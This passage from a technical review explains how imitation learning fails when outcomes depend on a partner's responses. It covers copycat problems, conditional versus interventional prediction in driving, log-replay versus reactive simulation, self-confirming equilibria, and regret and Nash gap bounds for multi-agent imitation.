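| History, with more weight on rare actions | 20.3 | 14.7 |

Randomly dropping past frames made almost no difference. The next method, from the 2020 paper, trains a second network to guess the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and trains the imitator to make those guesses wrong. It had worked well when the input was a list of joint positions, more than tripling the hopping robot's reward, but it helped only a little with images.

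The most successful method gives more weight to frames in which the action changes. A small network first learns to predict each action from the previous ones alone. Where it fails, something other than habit probably caused the action, so those frames count for more when the imitator trains. In one test drive, the ordinary imitator that saw past frames sped into a slow car, while the reweighted one slowed down. When the car's speed was provided as an input, however, the method did no better than using a single frame. Too much extra weight also made the car leave its lane at times, because the imitator had learned too little from ordinary driving.

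*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) tested for copying with an intervention that gave the agent no reason to stop. The intervention still changed the behavior of an ordinary imitator with history in 40.9% of samples, compared with 23.0% for the reweighting method and 16.2% for the paper's own method.

*Game-TARS* uses a simpler form of reweighting at a much larger scale, with over 20,000 hours of play. If an action has been the same for k steps in a row, its loss gets the weight

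ω = (1/2)^(k−1)

The first step of a new action has a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. Ana's eighty frames in the doorway then have a combined weight of just under 2, and the first frame of her sprint has a weight of 1. That frame's share of the total rises from about 1% to a third.

With this loss, the model's overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on non-repeated actions rose from 12% to 39%. Despite the lower overall accuracy, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 22.2% in Minecraft combat tasks, though only from 44.9% to 46.2% in tasks that involved exploring and handling objects.

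Reweighting has two weaknesses when conduct depends on a partner. It emphasizes every moment when Ana's input changes, and most of those moments involve corners and enemies, so the ones that involve Ben may still contribute little to the training signal. Like removing idle stretches, it also gives less weight to the frames in which she holds still because Ben hasn't fired yet, so an imitator could learn to leave the doorway too readily.

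Another approach is to record where the demonstrator is looking. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to direct an imitator's attention to the relevant parts of the picture. In one driving example, the imitator attends to an oncoming bicycle that it must yield to before turning left. The method would suit rescues, since Ana presumably looks at Ben before she turns back, but it was not designed to prevent action copying.

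Copying seems to be a smaller problem than it was in 2019. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that robot policies with long histories usually avoid catastrophic failure. They still did worse than short-history policies on some tasks, especially with half the usual data, even as their loss on held-out demonstrations improved. How much worse they did also depended on the network's design. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), longer histories caused problems in one simulated pushing task, possibly because its sparse graphics made different situations look alike. On the other tasks, several methods of training with long histories worked readily.

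### Telling neglect from missing information

When a learner neglects cues that are in the recording, more data and larger models can fix the problem, but they can't supply cues that were never recorded. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that some cloned policy performs as well as the demonstrator if there are no hidden confounders, but that this isn't guaranteed if there are. So when neglect is the only problem, the imitator could have learned a good policy, but training failed to find it.

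A developer can find out which problem an imitator has by first checking whether the cue is visible in the original footage and in the shrunken frames that the imitator receives. People can watch Ana's footage and mark when Ben is hurt, and the developer can train a separate network to detect his injury from the shrunken frames. If the network succeeds but the imitator acts the same whether or not Ben is hurt, the imitator isn't using the cue. If people can see the injury in the original footage but the network can't detect it in the shrunken frames, the developer should give the imitator higher-resolution frames before collecting more matches.

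If the footage doesn't contain a cue, the imitator can at best learn an average. Suppose ten moments look identical on Ana's screen, but Ben is down in three of them. Ana hears him call and goes back only in those three. The best possible imitator then goes back 30% of the time, whether or not Ben is down.

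## What the partner would have done

Even a recording that included Ben's voice, screen and key presses would show only how he responded to what Ana did, not how he would have responded if she had tried something else.

### A thousand meetings in a narrow street

Ana and Ben drive to work in opposite directions along a street where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle. A camera in Ana's car has recorded 1,000 of their meetings. In every one, Ana slows down and Ben drives through first. Ben may always go first, whatever the other driver does, or he may go only because Ana has slowed, and would stop if she kept going.

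Both theories predict the log perfectly, because Ana slowed every time. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative odds where they were:

odds after the log = odds before × P(log | Ben always goes) / P(log | Ben goes if she slows) = odds before × 1/1

Another million meetings of the same kind would not change the odds. Yet an imitator that takes Ana's place and doesn't slow down will crash if Ben always goes first, but will get through safely if he was responding to her.

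An imitator that slows every time never needs to know what Ben would have done if it hadn't. Ben's response matters when the imitator slows too late, when a developer adjusts it to waste less time, or when someone tests it in a simulator, which has to generate the movements of Ben's car. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that simulators trained on passive recordings have this problem in general, because the recordings don't establish how other road users would respond to a different action.

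### Seeing an action and imposing it

Now add 50 meetings in which Ana keeps going and Ben waits. A model trained on this log will predict that Ben waits whenever Ana keeps going, since that is what happened 50 times out of 50. But perhaps Ben had pulled over to take a phone call on those days, and Ana kept going because she saw him pull over. If an imitator keeps going every day, Ben will wait only on the days when he has a call:

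P(Ben waits | Ana keeps going) = 50/50 = 1

P(Ben waits | do(Ana keeps going)) = 50/1,050 ≈ 0.05

The "do" means that someone imposes the action regardless of what Ben is doing. A conditional prediction is about what Ben probably does, given that we saw Ana keep going, while an interventional prediction is about what he would do if we made her keep going.

Driving researchers have often trained models to make conditional predictions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the aim as answering questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" During training, the model receives one vehicle's actual future path and learns to predict another's. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, objected that a planner needs interventional predictions and that conditional ones can make it overconfident.

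To see why, let a_t and b_t be Ana's and Ben's moves at step t, and let h_t be everything both of them did before it. If each driver reacts only to h_t, the conditional probability of Ben's whole path b, given Ana's whole path a, is

P(b | a) ∝ Π_t P(b_t | h_t) P(a_t | h_t)

The factor P(a_t | h_t) is the probability that Ana would make her move after what Ben had just done. It favors the versions of Ben's path that would have made her move sensible. Ana rarely speeds up toward a narrow gap unless Ben is already stopping, so a model that knows she sped up will infer that he was stopping. If someone imposes her path, her moves no longer carry any information about his, and the factor drops out:

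P(b | do(a)) = Π_t P(b_t | h_t)

Tang and colleagues simulated a case in which the two predictions differ. A human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 meters per second and the robot at 5, so the human would arrive first and has the right of way. The robot accelerates hard anyway. In the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers imposed the robot's plan and ran the simulation 10,000 times, the human sometimes didn't yield. Even when he did, he started braking much later than in the conditional prediction.

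They then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a leading forecasting model, using nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. What a car does between two and six seconds from now can't affect what other people do in the next two seconds, because they don't know about it yet. The researchers therefore split the car's future path into three two-second pieces and measured how much each piece improved the forecast of other road users' first two seconds. By their figures for average error, about 39% of the improvement came from the two later pieces, though the amount varied greatly between scenes. After they blocked the connection that gave the model a summary of the whole path, the later pieces contributed almost nothing.

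Accuracy scores did not reveal the fault. They measured how much probability a model gave to the paths people actually took. The original model scored 13.4% better than a model given no information about the car's future, while the corrected model scored only 4.8% better. Tang and colleagues argue that any accuracy test on recordings will favor the conditional model, because the recorded drivers were all responding to each other.

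The correction wouldn't be enough to determine what Ben does in the narrow street. The interventional formula still needs P(b_t | h_t) for a history in which Ana failed to slow, and the original 1,000 meetings include no such history. The formula also assumes that nothing outside h_t influenced both drivers. A road worker just out of frame who was waving Ben through and holding Ana back would be a hidden confounder, and even a model that respects the order of events would mispredict what Ben does. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to be accurate for every possible plan is generally impractical with recorded data. They suggest adding a detector that warns the planner when a plan is unlike anything in the recordings.

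### Testing against traffic that can't respond

Developers usually test a driving system in simulation before it meets real traffic. The easiest way to move the other road users is log replay, in which they follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, calls road users simulated this way non-reactive agents. In the narrow street, log replay amounts to assuming that Ben always goes first. If the tested car keeps going, the replayed Ben drives into it, even if the real Ben would have stopped.

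Under log replay, a car can also be penalized for courtesy. Suppose Ana drove past a pedestrian who was waiting to cross, and the tested car, in Ana's place, stops for the pedestrian. The car behind repeats its path from the day Ana didn't stop, so it hits the tested car, and the collision counts against the tested car. The pedestrian's behavior is replayed too, so she stays on the curb even though the car has stopped for her.

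At other times, log replay makes poor driving look better than it is. Another driver may have opened a gap for Ana because she signaled early and moved over slowly. In the replay, the gap also opens for a car that cuts across without warning.

*LitSim* (2024) gives an example of each kind of unrealistic collision. In a replayed highway scene, the tested car changed lanes and was hit by a vehicle that couldn't detect it. In a replayed left turn across traffic, the tested car slowed down and was still hit. When the researchers' own model took control of the other vehicle, that vehicle slowed or yielded in both cases.

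*SimNet* (2021) reports that a planner trained by behavior cloning had 60 rear collisions under log replay and 2 in traffic that had learned to respond. But errors of passiveness, in which the car hangs back or fails to move, rose from 32 under log replay to 124 with responsive traffic. That increase of 92 is larger than the total number of rear collisions, so it can't consist only of cases that log replay had counted as crashes. Log replay had counted crashes that a following driver would have avoided, and had also missed much of the planner's excessive caution.

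Researchers keep using log replay because the replayed movements are human by definition. *TreeIRL* (2025) gives this reason and limits the damage by keeping each simulation to 20 seconds and counting only collisions that the tested car could have avoided by slowing down. This rule leaves out collisions in which a courteous car is hit from behind, but it still counts a collision between the replayed Ben and an assertive car that Ben would have let through, because that car could always have avoided it by slowing down.

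Log replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. *REINS* (2026) took recorded highway traffic and made vehicles within 50 meters of the tested car respond to it once they began to interact. The collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for the paper's own planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the strongest competitor.

### Testing against traffic that responds

The standard alternative in nuPlan is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. nuPlan applies it only to vehicles. *Towards learning-based planning* explains that simulated pedestrians and cyclists don't react because real ones often behave uncooperatively and are hard to model. nuPlan is therefore poorly suited to studying how the people a car most needs to protect would respond to it.

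The vehicles' responses are also limited. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that these rule-following drivers can't see a car in the next lane, so they ignore it while it tries to merge, then brake too hard once it is in front of them. A planner can exploit this by merging aggressively, since the car behind will always brake.

The difference matters especially for imitators. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation scored between 85 and 90 out of 100 under log replay but struggled to adapt to the rule-following traffic. In their training data, other drivers had responded only to the demonstrator.

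Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the rules with SMART, a model that learns from recordings to predict each vehicle's next half second of movement. They tested 14 planners in both kinds of traffic, and nearly all scored lower with SMART. Many did better in lane changes and turns, though, because the SMART vehicles reacted to the planner's car from other lanes. The simulation always used SMART's most likely prediction, so it may hide the risk from a driver who would probably yield but might not.

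Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the rules with a different learned model. It controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest replay their recorded paths. Both groups used the same set of difficult scenarios, which makes it possible to compare their results:

| Scores out of 100 | Rules (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Learned (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Rules (Peng and colleagues) | Learned (Peng and colleagues) |
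|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF, an imitator | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner, an imitator | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |

The two groups' scores agree to within two points when the traffic follows rules, but the groups get different best planners when the traffic is learned. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in one simulation and loses to it by 8 in the other. Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners. But the human's recorded path scores so well in their benchmark that the traffic may be staying closer to the original recording, which would favor planners that imitate the human. We can't determine from the recordings which simulation is right, because they don't include anyone's response to these planners.

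A more direct test is to impose a path that the recorded car didn't take and see whether the simulated traffic responds safely. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) contains 2,636 such scenarios built from nuPlan, with paths chosen to force other vehicles to react but leave them able to avoid a crash. Under log replay, the tested car collided with something in 83% of the scenarios, and an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario were at fault for hitting it. With six learned models, that average fell to between 0.14 and 0.62, so the models had learned something about responding to unfamiliar behavior.

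The models did much better when they also controlled the tested car. When SMART moved everyone, about one vehicle per 80 scenarios was at fault in a collision with the tested car, compared with about one per seven scenarios when the tested car's path was imposed from outside. Some of the increase must come from the imposed paths, which Zhang and colleagues selected for conflict. But a model that moves both cars can also make Ana slow whenever Ben goes, so it never has to handle what happens when she doesn't.

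Realistic movement did not guarantee good responses either. The model CTG stayed closer to the recorded paths than the model MTR, with an average error of 1.9 meters against 2.5. Yet when the tested car's path was imposed, CTG's vehicles caused more than four times as many collisions as MTR's.

*ReactDrive* (2026) extends this kind of test to generated video. The researchers changed the path of the car carrying the camera and asked people to compare videos from several models. The raters preferred *ReactDrive*'s videos for how other road users reacted. They could judge whether a reaction looked plausible, but nobody could check it against what that road user would really have done.

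Even with perfect simulated drivers, a test can favor imitation if its score rewards staying close to the human's path. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) found this bias in some of the rules used to score planners, and found that it persisted in reactive traffic. A planner would lose points for choosing a different but equally safe way through the narrow street.

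### The robot that finds no way through

Unlike the overconfident robot, one that plans with forecasts of other people can fail by being too cautious. For example, three people might walk side by side toward a robot that is 60 centimeters wide, with gaps of 40 centimeters between them. If the robot forecasts each person's path as though the robot weren't there, it finds no gap wide enough and stops. A person in its place would keep walking, and the others would shift a little to make room.

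Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes needless detours. They concluded that freezing had little to do with the quality of the individual forecasts or their uncertainty. In the example, even a perfect forecast of how the three would walk without the robot leaves only 40-centimeter gaps. Trautman, Ma and colleagues argued in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it predicts that people will cooperate, and they built a model around that idea.

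In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) tested how much such expectations help a driving system. Their planner considers five rough plans, such as changing lanes early or late, and forecasts how the surrounding traffic would respond to each. At every step of the forecast, it replaces the car's predicted move with the planned one, so the other vehicles respond only to what the car has already done. This preserves the order of events that Tang and colleagues' test checks. In 30 lane-change scenarios, the planner scored 89.1. Its score fell by 4.4 points when its forecasts ignored its plan, mainly because the car made less progress. In a broader set of difficult scenarios, ignoring the plan made almost no difference.

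The other drivers in these tests were simulated too, so the gain shows that the planner anticipated the simulator's drivers better. In the narrow street, expecting cooperation from Ben would get the car moving, but it would be dangerous if he always goes first.

### False beliefs that nobody tests

Ana herself may never learn which kind of driver Ben is. Suppose slowing costs her five seconds, and a minor crash would cost her 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours of repairs and paperwork. If q is the probability that Ben would stop for her, keeping going costs her (1 − q) × 50,000 seconds on average. She should therefore keep going only if

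(1 − q) × 50,000 < 5, or q > 0.9999

Even if she is 99% sure that he would stop, she is better off slowing down. If he would always stop, she loses 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, over the 1,000 meetings by doing so. But because she never keeps going, she never learns whether he would stop.

Economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, 1993) defined it as one in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about what would happen otherwise can be false, because nobody sees evidence against them as long as everyone keeps playing the same way. Ana may slow because she wrongly believes that Ben would never stop, while Ben keeps going because he correctly believes that she always slows.

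The calculation also shows why the missing evidence is often the most important. Ana avoids driving on because it could be disastrous, so the log doesn't include how Ben would have responded. An imitator that copies her perfectly stays safe because it avoids driving on too. It loses that protection if a developer speeds it up or an error makes it brake late.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) connects these false beliefs to Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past economic data may stop holding when a government changes its policy, because people change their behavior in response. Putting an imitator in Ana's seat can be the same kind of policy change for oncoming drivers.

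Knowing what Ben wants can help us infer what he would have done when the log doesn't show it. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies players who use knowledge of what others want to reason about how they would respond. Ben presumably doesn't want to crash either, so he would probably stop if he saw in time that Ana wasn't slowing. That is a good reason to favor one theory over the other, but it comes from knowledge about people rather than the log, and it would fail if Ben were looking at his phone.

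### When ordinary variation supplies the answer

Real logs are less uniform than Ana's 1,000 meetings, and some of the variation works like an experiment. Suppose that on 20 mornings low sun hid Ben's car from Ana, so she didn't slow, and he stopped every time. The sun was only in her eyes, so it had nothing to do with how he was inclined to drive. These 20 meetings rule out the theory that he always goes first. The 50 phone-call meetings didn't, because in those Ana was responding to Ben.

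So we can learn Ben's response from the log if Ana sometimes acts differently for reasons unrelated to what he is about to do, or for reasons the log records well enough to correct for. Ben must also have been able to notice the difference. Games may offer many such cases. For instance, a brief network delay can hold back Ana's key press at a random moment, so her character starts running later than she intended. The order of events in the footage also helps. If Ben starts braking only after Ana has failed to slow, he is probably responding to her rather than pulling over to take a call.

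The number of cases needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Twenty stops out of twenty show that Ben can respond, but at the usual 95% confidence level they are still compatible with a 14% chance that he fails to stop next time. To show that this chance is below the 1 in 10,000 that Ana would need, the log would have to contain about 30,000 such meetings without a failure. It would also have to include any failures that occurred, because leaving out crashes removes the drivers who didn't stop and makes other people look more accommodating than they are.

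Pooling recordings from many drivers adds variety, since some push through where Ana would slow. But assertive drivers may have bigger cars or drive on different streets, and Ben might stop for a van but not for Ana's hatchback.

Small departures from the usual behavior are easier to learn about. Ana doesn't always slow to the same speed, and if Ben sets off a little later whenever she slows a little less, the log gives some evidence of how he would react if she slowed slightly less still. Distelzweig and colleagues similarly assume that other drivers respond to the general intention behind a plan, so a forecast made for one path should hold for others close to it. Their planner adjusts its path but is penalized for moving away from the one used in the forecast. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time margin from other vehicles fell by more than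 six points in both sets of scenarios, because it was relying on responses that the model had forecast for a different path.

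## What the demonstrator would have done if others had acted differently

Suppose Ana and Ben play a simpler game. In every round, each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 point each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of situations in which each side does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average, and neither player knows which round will be the last.

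Ana and Ben both cooperate in the first round, and then each copies the other's previous move, so they cooperate in every round of every recorded game. An imitator trained on Ana's moves could learn the rule "always cooperate", which fits every recorded move.

Now suppose Ben starts defecting in every round. Against Ana, he gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14 over ten rounds. Against her clone, he gets 5 points every time, for a total of 50. If he had kept cooperating, he would have earned 30 against either. Defecting therefore lowers his total by 16 points against Ana and raises it by 20 against the clone.

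Here the log doesn't show how Ana would respond to something Ben never did. In the narrow street, the missing response was Ben's, to something Ana never did. The imitator has to supply Ana's response itself, so the problem remains even if its developers know exactly what Ben is like.

"Always cooperate" is only one of the rules that fit the log. A clone that copies frequencies picks at random in situations the log doesn't contain, so it would cooperate half the time after a defection. A constant defector would then earn 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 points on average, slightly more than it would earn by cooperating.

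### Sanctions that never appear

Ana's readiness to retaliate doesn't appear in the log because it deters the behavior that would provoke her. The same may be true in the shooter. Suppose she and Ben always split the ammunition they find, and she would stop covering him if he took it all. If he knows that, he never takes it all, so she never stops covering him. A thousand hours of fair splits would look the same if Ana would tolerate anything and Ben were simply generous.

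The better a sanction deters cheating, the fewer examples of it a log will contain. An imitator that lacks the sanction may still do well at first, because partners who are used to people expect to be punished if they cheat. A test with such partners would not reveal the problem, which begins only when someone cheats and goes unpunished.

An imitator can also be too harsh. A clone that never cooperates again after a single defection fits the log just as well as one that always cooperates. Suppose Ben defects by mistake in the first round of a ten-round game and cooperates from then on. He scores 29 points against Ana, who retaliates once and then cooperates again, but 5 against the unforgiving clone.

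### Measuring what a copy gets wrong

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) worked out how to measure this kind of failure in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They imagine a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each player, which the player is free to ignore. The mediator learns from records of an earlier mediator. We can think of the recommendations to Ana and Ben as their policies.

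Let σ_E stand for the demonstrators' policies and σ for the imitators'. Let J_i(σ) be the total reward that player i can expect when everyone follows σ, and J_i(σ, φ) the reward when player i deviates in some way φ while the others carry on. The value gap is the most that any player loses when imitators replace the demonstrators and nobody deviates:

value gap = max_i [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

The regret of a set of policies is the most that any player could gain by deviating from them alone, and the regret gap compares the imitators' regret with the demonstrators':

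R(σ) = max_i max_φ [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)]

regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

In the dilemma, the clones earn 30 points each, as Ana and Ben do, so the value gap is zero. Neither player can gain by deviating from Ana and Ben's policies, but either could gain 20 points by deviating from the clones' policies, so the regret gap is 20.

Other researchers use the Nash gap, which measures how far policies are from a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The gap is either the largest gain any one player could make by such a change or, in some papers on two-player games, the sum of both players' gains. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium, their regret is zero, and the largest-gain version equals the regret gap.

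To show why a small value gap doesn't guarantee a small regret gap, Tang and colleagues split a player's gain from deviating into three parts:

J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

For Ben's constant defection, this is 20 = 36 − 16 + 0. The 0 is his value gap, which ordinary imitation learning tries to reduce. The −16 is what he would gain or lose by defecting against the real Ana, which the learner can't change. The 36 is how much better defection works against the clone than against Ana, and it depends entirely on how Ana would have responded. With only one actor, there is nobody else to respond, and the value gap and regret gap are always equal.

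A small regret gap isn't enough either. If both imitators always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, so their regret is zero. But they earn 10 points each instead of 30. A developer who wants a good copy has to check both measures.

### A perfect match that still fails

Tang and colleagues also proved that an imitator can match the record perfectly and still have a large regret gap. A perfect match here means having the same occupancy measure, which is the share of time the players spend in each state taking each combination of actions. Two sets of policies with the same occupancy measure get the same score under every possible scoring rule, as long as nobody deviates.

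In one example, two players share the same rewards and can each choose among three actions, a1, a2 and a3. At the start, the demonstrators both choose a1, which puts them on a path that never gives any reward. If the first player chose a2 instead, the pair would reach a state that never occurs in the record. From there, they could enter a second path, which gives 1 point per step, if the first player chose a2 and the second chose a1. But the demonstrators would both have chosen a3 in that state, so the first player could not have reached the second path alone.

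The imitators do what the demonstrators do in every recorded state. In the unrecorded state, both imitators choose a1. The first player can then open the second path by choosing a2 twice and gain H − 2 points in a game of H steps. The demonstrators' regret is zero, so the regret gap in a 100-step game is 98, even though the imitators and demonstrators have the same occupancy measure.

The example proves that the record can't determine the regret gap, but this deviation helps both players because they share their rewards. In the dilemma, by contrast, Ben's extra points come at the clone's expense, and the clone gets nothing in any round.

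### How much coverage is enough

Freihaut and colleagues asked how many recorded games a clone needs when one player's gain is the other's loss. Their answer depends on how well the log covers the states that someone would visit in order to exploit the clone. Let μ_E and ν_E be Ana's and Ben's policies, μ̂ and ν̂ their clones, and d(s) the share of time spent in state s. For Ben as the exploiter, the coverage coefficient is

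max_ν max_s d^{μ_E, ν}(s) / d^{μ_E, ν_E}(s)

where ν runs over Ben's best responses to Ana's clone. The numerator is how often a state would come up if he played one of those responses against the real Ana, and the denominator is how often it comes up in the log. If a state makes up 10% of the first and 0.1% of the second, the ratio is 100. Adding the same quantity with Ana as the exploiter gives the full coefficient, C. With probability at least 1 − δ,

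Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(S A log²(2S/δ) / N)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of recorded games, and γ the chance that the game continues after each step, so the average game lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps. Halving the bound takes four times as many games, and if C is ten times as large, keeping the same bound takes a hundred times as many. If a best response leads to a state that the log doesn't contain, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

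Freihaut and colleagues proved that this problem extends beyond cloning. For any method of learning from a fixed log, there is a game with infinite C in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ). Neither more data nor complete knowledge of where each action leads helps. In the earlier example from Tang and colleagues, a learner with that knowledge could have steered back toward states that the demonstrators visited. That isn't possible in the new game, because different combinations of actions in the critical state lead to different new states, and the learner can't tell from the log which combination the demonstrators would have chosen.

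The learner in this proof has a description of how the game works but not of the players' rewards. If it also had the rewards, it could ignore the log and calculate an equilibrium.

Cloning can fail even when each demonstrator's policy is the only best response to the other's, contrary to what the first paper suggested. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-state game. In the first state, Ben chooses whether to move to a state where nothing happens or to one where he and Ana play a guessing game that favors her. A sensible Ben never enters the guessing game, so the log has no examples of it and Ana's clone can't learn from the log how to play it. Although entering would be a mistake against Ana, Ben can profit from it against the clone. No method limited to the log can bring the expected Nash gap below (H − 1)/60, where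 H is the number of steps.

The dilemma has the same structure. No best response to the real Ana involves defecting first, so the coverage coefficient shows no problem when we calculate it for the original players. The problem appears only when we consider how someone would play against a flawed copy of her. The second paper therefore uses a stricter coefficient, C_max, which takes into account best responses to every possible policy.

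In the worst case, any method that learns from a fixed log needs at least a number of recorded games proportional to C_max/g² to reduce the Nash gap to g. Cloning needs at most a number proportional to C_max²/g². Both bounds grow with 1/g², so a cleverer algorithm can't improve on cloning's dependence on g, and the developers would need a different kind of data to do so.

These proofs treat every state as unrelated to every other, so the learner can't use what Ana does in one state to predict what she would do in another. Real learners do generalize between states, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) showed that coverage of similar states can replace coverage of the exact state if the learner's representation of the game captures the relevant similarities. The paper tested this on a 3-by-3 grid where two players race to a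 corner. With two hand-designed representations, cloning fit the training data perfectly but still failed. With a third, which used a neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. Viano and colleagues note that finding a suitable representation is hard and depends on the game.

A learner might have seen Ana retaliate in another game and expect her to do the same in the dilemma. But it might also expect her to be as kind as she is to beginners, and it can't tell from the log of the dilemma which expectation is right.

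### When a clone is safe

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, looked for conditions under which a small imitation error guarantees a small Nash gap. They proved that if the demonstrators visit every state, imitators who exactly match the demonstrators' occupancy measure recover their equilibrium.

Imitators can visit each state as often as the demonstrators did and still have a large Nash gap. In the paper's example, two players with shared rewards move among three states. The demonstrators always use the same pair of actions, spend a third of their time in each state and earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step. In the imitators' version, the second player uses a different action. The pair still spends a third of its time in each state but now loses a point at every step. The second player could gain 5/3 of a point per step by switching back, so the Nash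 gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ), or about 167 points in a game that lasts 100 steps on average. Developers face this risk when they train on video that shows where people went but not everything they did, such as whether a driver waved someone through.

Demonstrators rarely visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues found that cloning is also safe if every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best for that player whatever policies the others follow. With n players and an average imitation error of ε on the recorded states, the Nash gap is then at most

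2nε / (1 − γ)²

If the demonstrator's policy is a dominant strategy, a best response to the clones can't beat it, so nobody gains by luring a clone into unfamiliar states. But most situations in which partners matter have no dominant strategy. In the repeated dilemma, for example, Ben should cooperate with someone who retaliates and defect against someone who doesn't.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as games get longer. For two players and an average length of 100 steps, or only five seconds of play at twenty frames a second, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 400. But the gap can never exceed 200 when rewards per step lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is informative only if the error is below 0.005.

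The paper's more general condition is that small changes in the other players' policies should lead only to small changes in a player's best response. The narrow street violates it. By the earlier calculation, Ana should keep going only if the chance that Ben stops is above 99.99%. If the real Ben stops 99.98% of the time and his clone 99.995% of the time, the clone is almost perfect, but Ana's best policy switches from always slowing to never slowing. Bergerault and colleagues call the condition best-response continuity. If an imitation error of ε can shift best responses by at most δ(ε), the bound becomes

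(2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)²

For dominant strategies, δ(ε) is zero. When δ(ε) jumps to its maximum for even the smallest error, the bound is useless. Making the players choose somewhat randomly can smooth out the jumps, since a player who is only slightly better off going first then goes first only slightly more often.

*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) gives a related result for games in which every player reacts to the behavior of a large crowd. Its upper bound on how much a player could gain by deviating from a clone's policy contains the factor (1 + L)^H, where L measures how strongly the game and the demonstrators respond to the crowd and H is the number of steps. If L is 0.1, the factor is about 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100. Actual clones may do much better than the bound.

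### Recording more or asking questions

There are two ways to find out what Ana would do if Ben defected: collect a log in which he sometimes does, or ask her.

Tang and colleagues analyzed both. Suppose first that the demonstrators spend at least a share β of their time in each state, and that a single wrong step never loses more than u points if the demonstrators play on from there. A clone with an average error of ε on the recorded states can then have a regret gap proportional to εuH/β. But β can shrink exponentially as games get longer. For example, if Ben defects by accident in 1% of rounds, he will do it three times in a row only about once in a million.

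Letting the imitators practice doesn't remove the dependence on β. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers from behavior the goals that would explain it, and then practices pursuing them. With a single actor, this method has a better guarantee than cloning because the learner sees where its own mistakes lead. With several players, its worst-case regret gap is as large as a clone's, because the learner can see where a deviation leads but not what the demonstrators would have done there.

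The MALICE algorithm removes the 1/β factor. It weights each recorded state by how often it would come up under a deviation, divided by how often it comes up in the log, and trains against the worst deviation. Its regret gap is proportional to εuH. If β and ε are both 0.001, u is 5 and H is 100, the gap is 0.5, compared with 500 for cloning, ignoring constants. But MALICE measures ε with those weights, so it has to be accurate in rare states for which it may have only a few examples. Reweighting makes better use of Ana's few recorded retaliations, but it can't help if the log contains none.

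BLADES, their second algorithm, needs no coverage. It runs the imitators while one player deviates, collects the demonstrators' recommendations for each state that comes up, retrains on them, and repeats for every possible deviation. Its regret gap is also proportional to εuH. In the dilemma, one or two questions to the demonstrators would be enough, such as "What would you do if Ben had just defected?"

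Both algorithms are impractical for larger games because they go through all possible deviations one by one. With two actions and only 20 states, there are more than a million fixed policies to consider. Freihaut and colleagues therefore designed two methods that query the demonstrators about selected states. MAIL-BRO uses a program that finds the best response to the current imitators, then queries the demonstrators about the states this response leads to. MURMAIL doesn't need that program, but it takes many more queries. It looks for states where the imitators' choices differ most from the demonstrators'. Their later MAIL-WARM first learns to reach every state reachable against a demonstrator, then clones the demonstrators' actions there.

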